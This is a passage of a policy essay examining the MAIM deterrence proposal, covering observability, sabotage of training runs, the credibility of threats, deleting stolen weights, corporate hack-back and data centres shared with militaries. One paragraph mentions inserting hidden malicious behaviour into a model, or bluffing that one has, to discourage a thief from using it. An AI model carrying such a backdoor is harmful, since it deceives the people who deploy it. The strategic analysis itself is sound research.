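In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress can also come from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government might also mistake an unrelated project for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it, as the United States might if China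 stockpiled chips for a national cloud service.

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He thinks rivals could see this happening. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, leaving rivals time to act.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent advanced AI development, thinks this line comes too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI also expects developers to approach it gradually, as AI does a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI finds the plan circular because rivals are supposed to get access for inspectors by threatening sabotage, but without inspectors they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

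Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would reduce the danger.

The spying that is supposed to prevent mistakes could also cause them. An intruder can often use the same access to read files or to destroy them, as Lin explained with his file cabinet example. A developer that found Chinese hackers in its training servers couldn't tell whether they were monitoring its progress or preparing to sabotage it. It would have good reason to assume sabotage, since under MAIM its rivals would have announced that they meant to do both.

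### Can they do enough damage?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI replies that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. If hackers corrupt a model on day 60 of its training and the engineers notice on day 70, the developer loses ten days plus the time for repairs. To do more harm, the hackers have to stay hidden for longer or break the hardware. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes,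 the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

Bombing would do more lasting damage, but Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He is restating a critique he wrote with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Much of his disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is about how many sites an attack would have to hit. They have a point if a frontier project depends on three or four enormous data centres, but Mazarr does if the developer can move the work to dozens of smaller ones.

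Past incidents support the critics on hacking, because the damage from cyber attacks has mostly been brief. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can work without stopping a project, because repeated delays and the cost of defending against further sabotage would slow a determined state and push it towards less alarming methods.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to protect model weights, because it works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Defences that keep out saboteurs would also keep out most thieves, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that people who want MAIM to succeed should not aim for security level five, the highest.

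Theft may even reduce the incentive to sabotage. A state that can steal the leader's best model has less reason to fear falling behind, provided it has enough chips to run the copy. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Better security would therefore make sabotage harder but perhaps more tempting, and nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger. This is a weak argument for leaving weights unprotected, since criminals could steal them too.

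### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made probably the most serious objection to MAIM. They argue that a state that stops its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to Blue, losing the project is worth 0, and Red's sabotage would succeed 80% of the time. Blue can expect 0.2 × 100 = 20 if it races and 0 if it gives up, so it does better by racing unless Red's sabotage is certain to succeed.

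Red can change Blue's mind in two ways. The first is to threaten further harm on top of the loss of the project. Blue would have to value avoiding that harm at more than 25, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. That means attacking things other than the project, and MIRI warns that MAIM would drift in this direction, with a much higher risk of war. The second is to offer to stop its own project too, which Blue should accept if it values a joint pause at more than 20. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something like this when they describe deterrence as a path to agreements that states can verify. On these numbers, though, the offer of a pause matters as much as the threat.

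Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, add that Red might be too frightened to carry out its threat. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, and it would presumably take a missile strike on its territory more seriously than a hack. Wildeford and Delaney also note that bombing a data centre, unlike training AI, is not a normal activity today.

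Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that threats can work without precise red lines. They say that no rival has taken down the American power grid by hacking, although the US government has never specified exactly how it would respond. But this example is weak evidence about deterrence, because attackers have other reasons to leave the grid alone, such as the difficulty of the operation and the loss of a source of intelligence.

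They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who will commit it. Yet they want the lower rungs of the ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, and the developer may mistake it for a software bug.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. His numbers also imply a less comfortable result, which he doesn't spell out:

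0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 17%

That is the chance that China sabotages American AI severely and the United States does not back down. Not all of these cases would end in war, and the inputs are one person's guesses. But if those guesses are right, the proposal is nearly as likely to produce a dangerous confrontation as to work.

Sabotage could also become common without deterring anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the United States and China. In the model, the two countries would gain most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. This result follows from the model's assumed payoffs, so it is more an illustration of the danger than a measurement of it.

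Critics of MAIM have proposed alternatives. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which a rival faces defeat. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their own harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows limited force, including targeted air strikes, as a last resort against states that break it.

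The United States hasn't publicly chosen between these approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear policy on weight theft and attacks on AI infrastructure a significant gap in American strategy. It recommends a detailed classified plan and a short, deliberately less specific public statement.

### How a victim might respond

None of the cyber escalation experiments and wargames described earlier tested sabotage of an AI project, so the evidence here is by analogy.

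The surveys mostly support a firebreak between hacking and physical force. By analogy, corrupting a training run should draw a milder response than a missile that destroys a data centre and kills some of the staff. Corrupting the run kills nobody, and the victim would need time to work out what had happened. France's mild reaction to the refrigeration attacks also supports this.

The analogy is less reliable if the hack destroys expensive hardware. Leal and Musgrave's respondents equated billions of dollars of damage with several deaths, and a large AI data centre costs billions. We can also learn little from it about leaders who believe that the project will decide which country is more powerful. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) reports that in a game about the AI race, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the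 front-runner. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which players who thought that the winner of the race would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Neither result comes from a controlled experiment, but both suggest that beliefs about AI would matter more than the means of attack.

In the nuclear wargame, teams whose exploit could disable the rival's nuclear forces for an unknown time tended to trust it too much and to plan physical attacks to follow it. A state that had just stopped a rival's training run would be in a similar position because it wouldn't know how long the interruption would last. It might feel that it had to bomb the data centre before the engineers restored the model.

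But the wargame's exploit appeared to take away the rival's ability to retaliate, which sabotaging an AI project would not do. The victim would still have all its nuclear missiles, and the attacker would know it. The attacker would also have days or weeks to decide, because restoring a training run poses no immediate threat of attack. It is therefore reasonable to expect attackers to be overconfident about the sabotage itself, but less reasonable to expect them to go on to use force, as the players did.

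### Deleting a stolen model

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so the aim of "recovering" them is to leave the thief without one.

To delete the thief's copy, hackers would have to break into some of the best-guarded computers in the thief's country, find every copy and erase them all before anyone disconnected a machine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose the hackers have a 95% chance of finding and erasing any given copy, and that their success with one doesn't affect the others:

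| Copies | Chance of erasing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

In practice, copies on the same network would probably survive or disappear together, which would help hackers trying to erase them. But hackers can't erase an offline drive in a safe. One such drive would defeat the operation, because every copy is the complete model. An intelligence service that had gone to the trouble of stealing the weights would surely keep one. Even if it didn't, the victim could never be sure that every copy was gone.

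Deletion is therefore less useful than sabotaging a model in training. A developer who has to go back to an earlier copy loses at least a few days of work, but a thief with a backup loses only the time it takes to load the file. MIRI's argument about sabotage applies even more strongly to deletion. If deletion fails, a government that still wants to stop the thief from using the model has to attack something harder to replace, such as the data centres that run the model, their power supply or the plants that make the chips. The targets get bigger at each step, and more of them serve people who have nothing to do with the theft.

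After a failed deletion, the thief also knows that someone has been inside its networks. If it kept the weights on a military network, its officers would have to consider what else the intruders had reached. An operation meant only to erase a file could then raise Acton's worry about malware in nuclear systems.

A victim might do better to make the thief distrust its copy. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States afraid to use an American model for sensitive work by inserting hidden malicious behaviour into it, or merely claiming to have done so. A developer could make the same claim about its stolen weights. The claim would destroy nothing and might keep the model out of the thief's military systems for a while, though the thief could still use it to write software.

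Deletion makes the most sense in the first hours after the theft, while the stolen file is still passing through a rented server and the thief may not yet have a second copy. A government would rarely be ready to act that fast, but the developer might be.

### A developer that hacks back

American law generally forbids companies from breaking into other people's computers, even to get back their own data, but a company might still try. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, its engineers reportedly got into a computer in Taiwan that the hackers were using and found signs of attacks on more than 30 other companies. No military confrontation followed, which is mildly encouraging. But Google isn't known to have destroyed anything, so the case is a weak guide to what would happen if a company wiped a Chinese intelligence service's servers.

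None of the survey experiments or wargames described earlier has a company as the attacker, and the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset leaves out private attackers. The closest evidence comes from studies of other attackers who are not clearly part of a state. Leal and Musgrave's respondents were less harsh towards civilian hackers than towards state agencies, and the West Point cadets were less willing to use force against Iran when it had acted through a proxy. By analogy, China might respond more mildly to a cyber operation by an American company than to one by US Cyber Command.

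However, a company differs from the proxies that states use to hide their own involvement, because it might act alone and have its government blamed. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI firms must assist their government whenever it asks, so officials in Beijing might assume that American firms do the same, especially those with military contracts. Washington would then have to prove that it had not ordered an attack. Prosecuting the company's executives would be fairly convincing, but it would take months and be unpopular if voters thought the company had only defended itself.

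The company would also know less than its government. It might blame the wrong country, destroy a server that American spies were secretly watching, or act without knowing that the two governments were in a tense negotiation. Private retaliation therefore seems more likely than a government operation to cause a crisis by mistake, even if the response to any single case were milder.

### Data centres that also serve armed forces

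The response to sabotage would depend partly on who else used the computers. If armed forces and AI developers shared data centres, the result could resemble the entanglement that worries Acton.

The American military and AI developers are publicly known to use some of the same cloud companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers both unclassified and secret work. Anthropic has trained models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and OpenAI has used Microsoft's and Oracle's data centres. The American military has also run Claude on Amazon's systems.

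This shows that the military and AI developers use the same companies, but not necessarily the same buildings. Amazon, for example, keeps its systems for secret and top-secret work separate from its public cloud. There seems to be no documented case of a nuclear command system in a data centre where a company trains frontier models. The known entanglement is therefore milder than the kind Acton describes. Bombing one training site might do the military little harm, but corrupting software that a provider uses across its whole business could affect both the military and AI developers.

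An attacker may not draw the line as carefully as the provider does. Iranian media, for example, justified the strike on Amazon in Bahrain by citing support for enemy forces. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres which train and run military AI will become plausible targets, much as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. Delaney warns that the victim may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

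The risk would be greatest in a confrontation over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a confrontation more likely to end in war. China might hack an American cloud provider to stop a training run and, in doing so, also interrupt the software that the US Navy uses to supply its ships. American commanders could reasonably take this for the start of an invasion. If China instead attacked the provider to slow the navy, it might accidentally halt a frontier AI project, and Washington might conclude that China was making its own bid for superintelligence.
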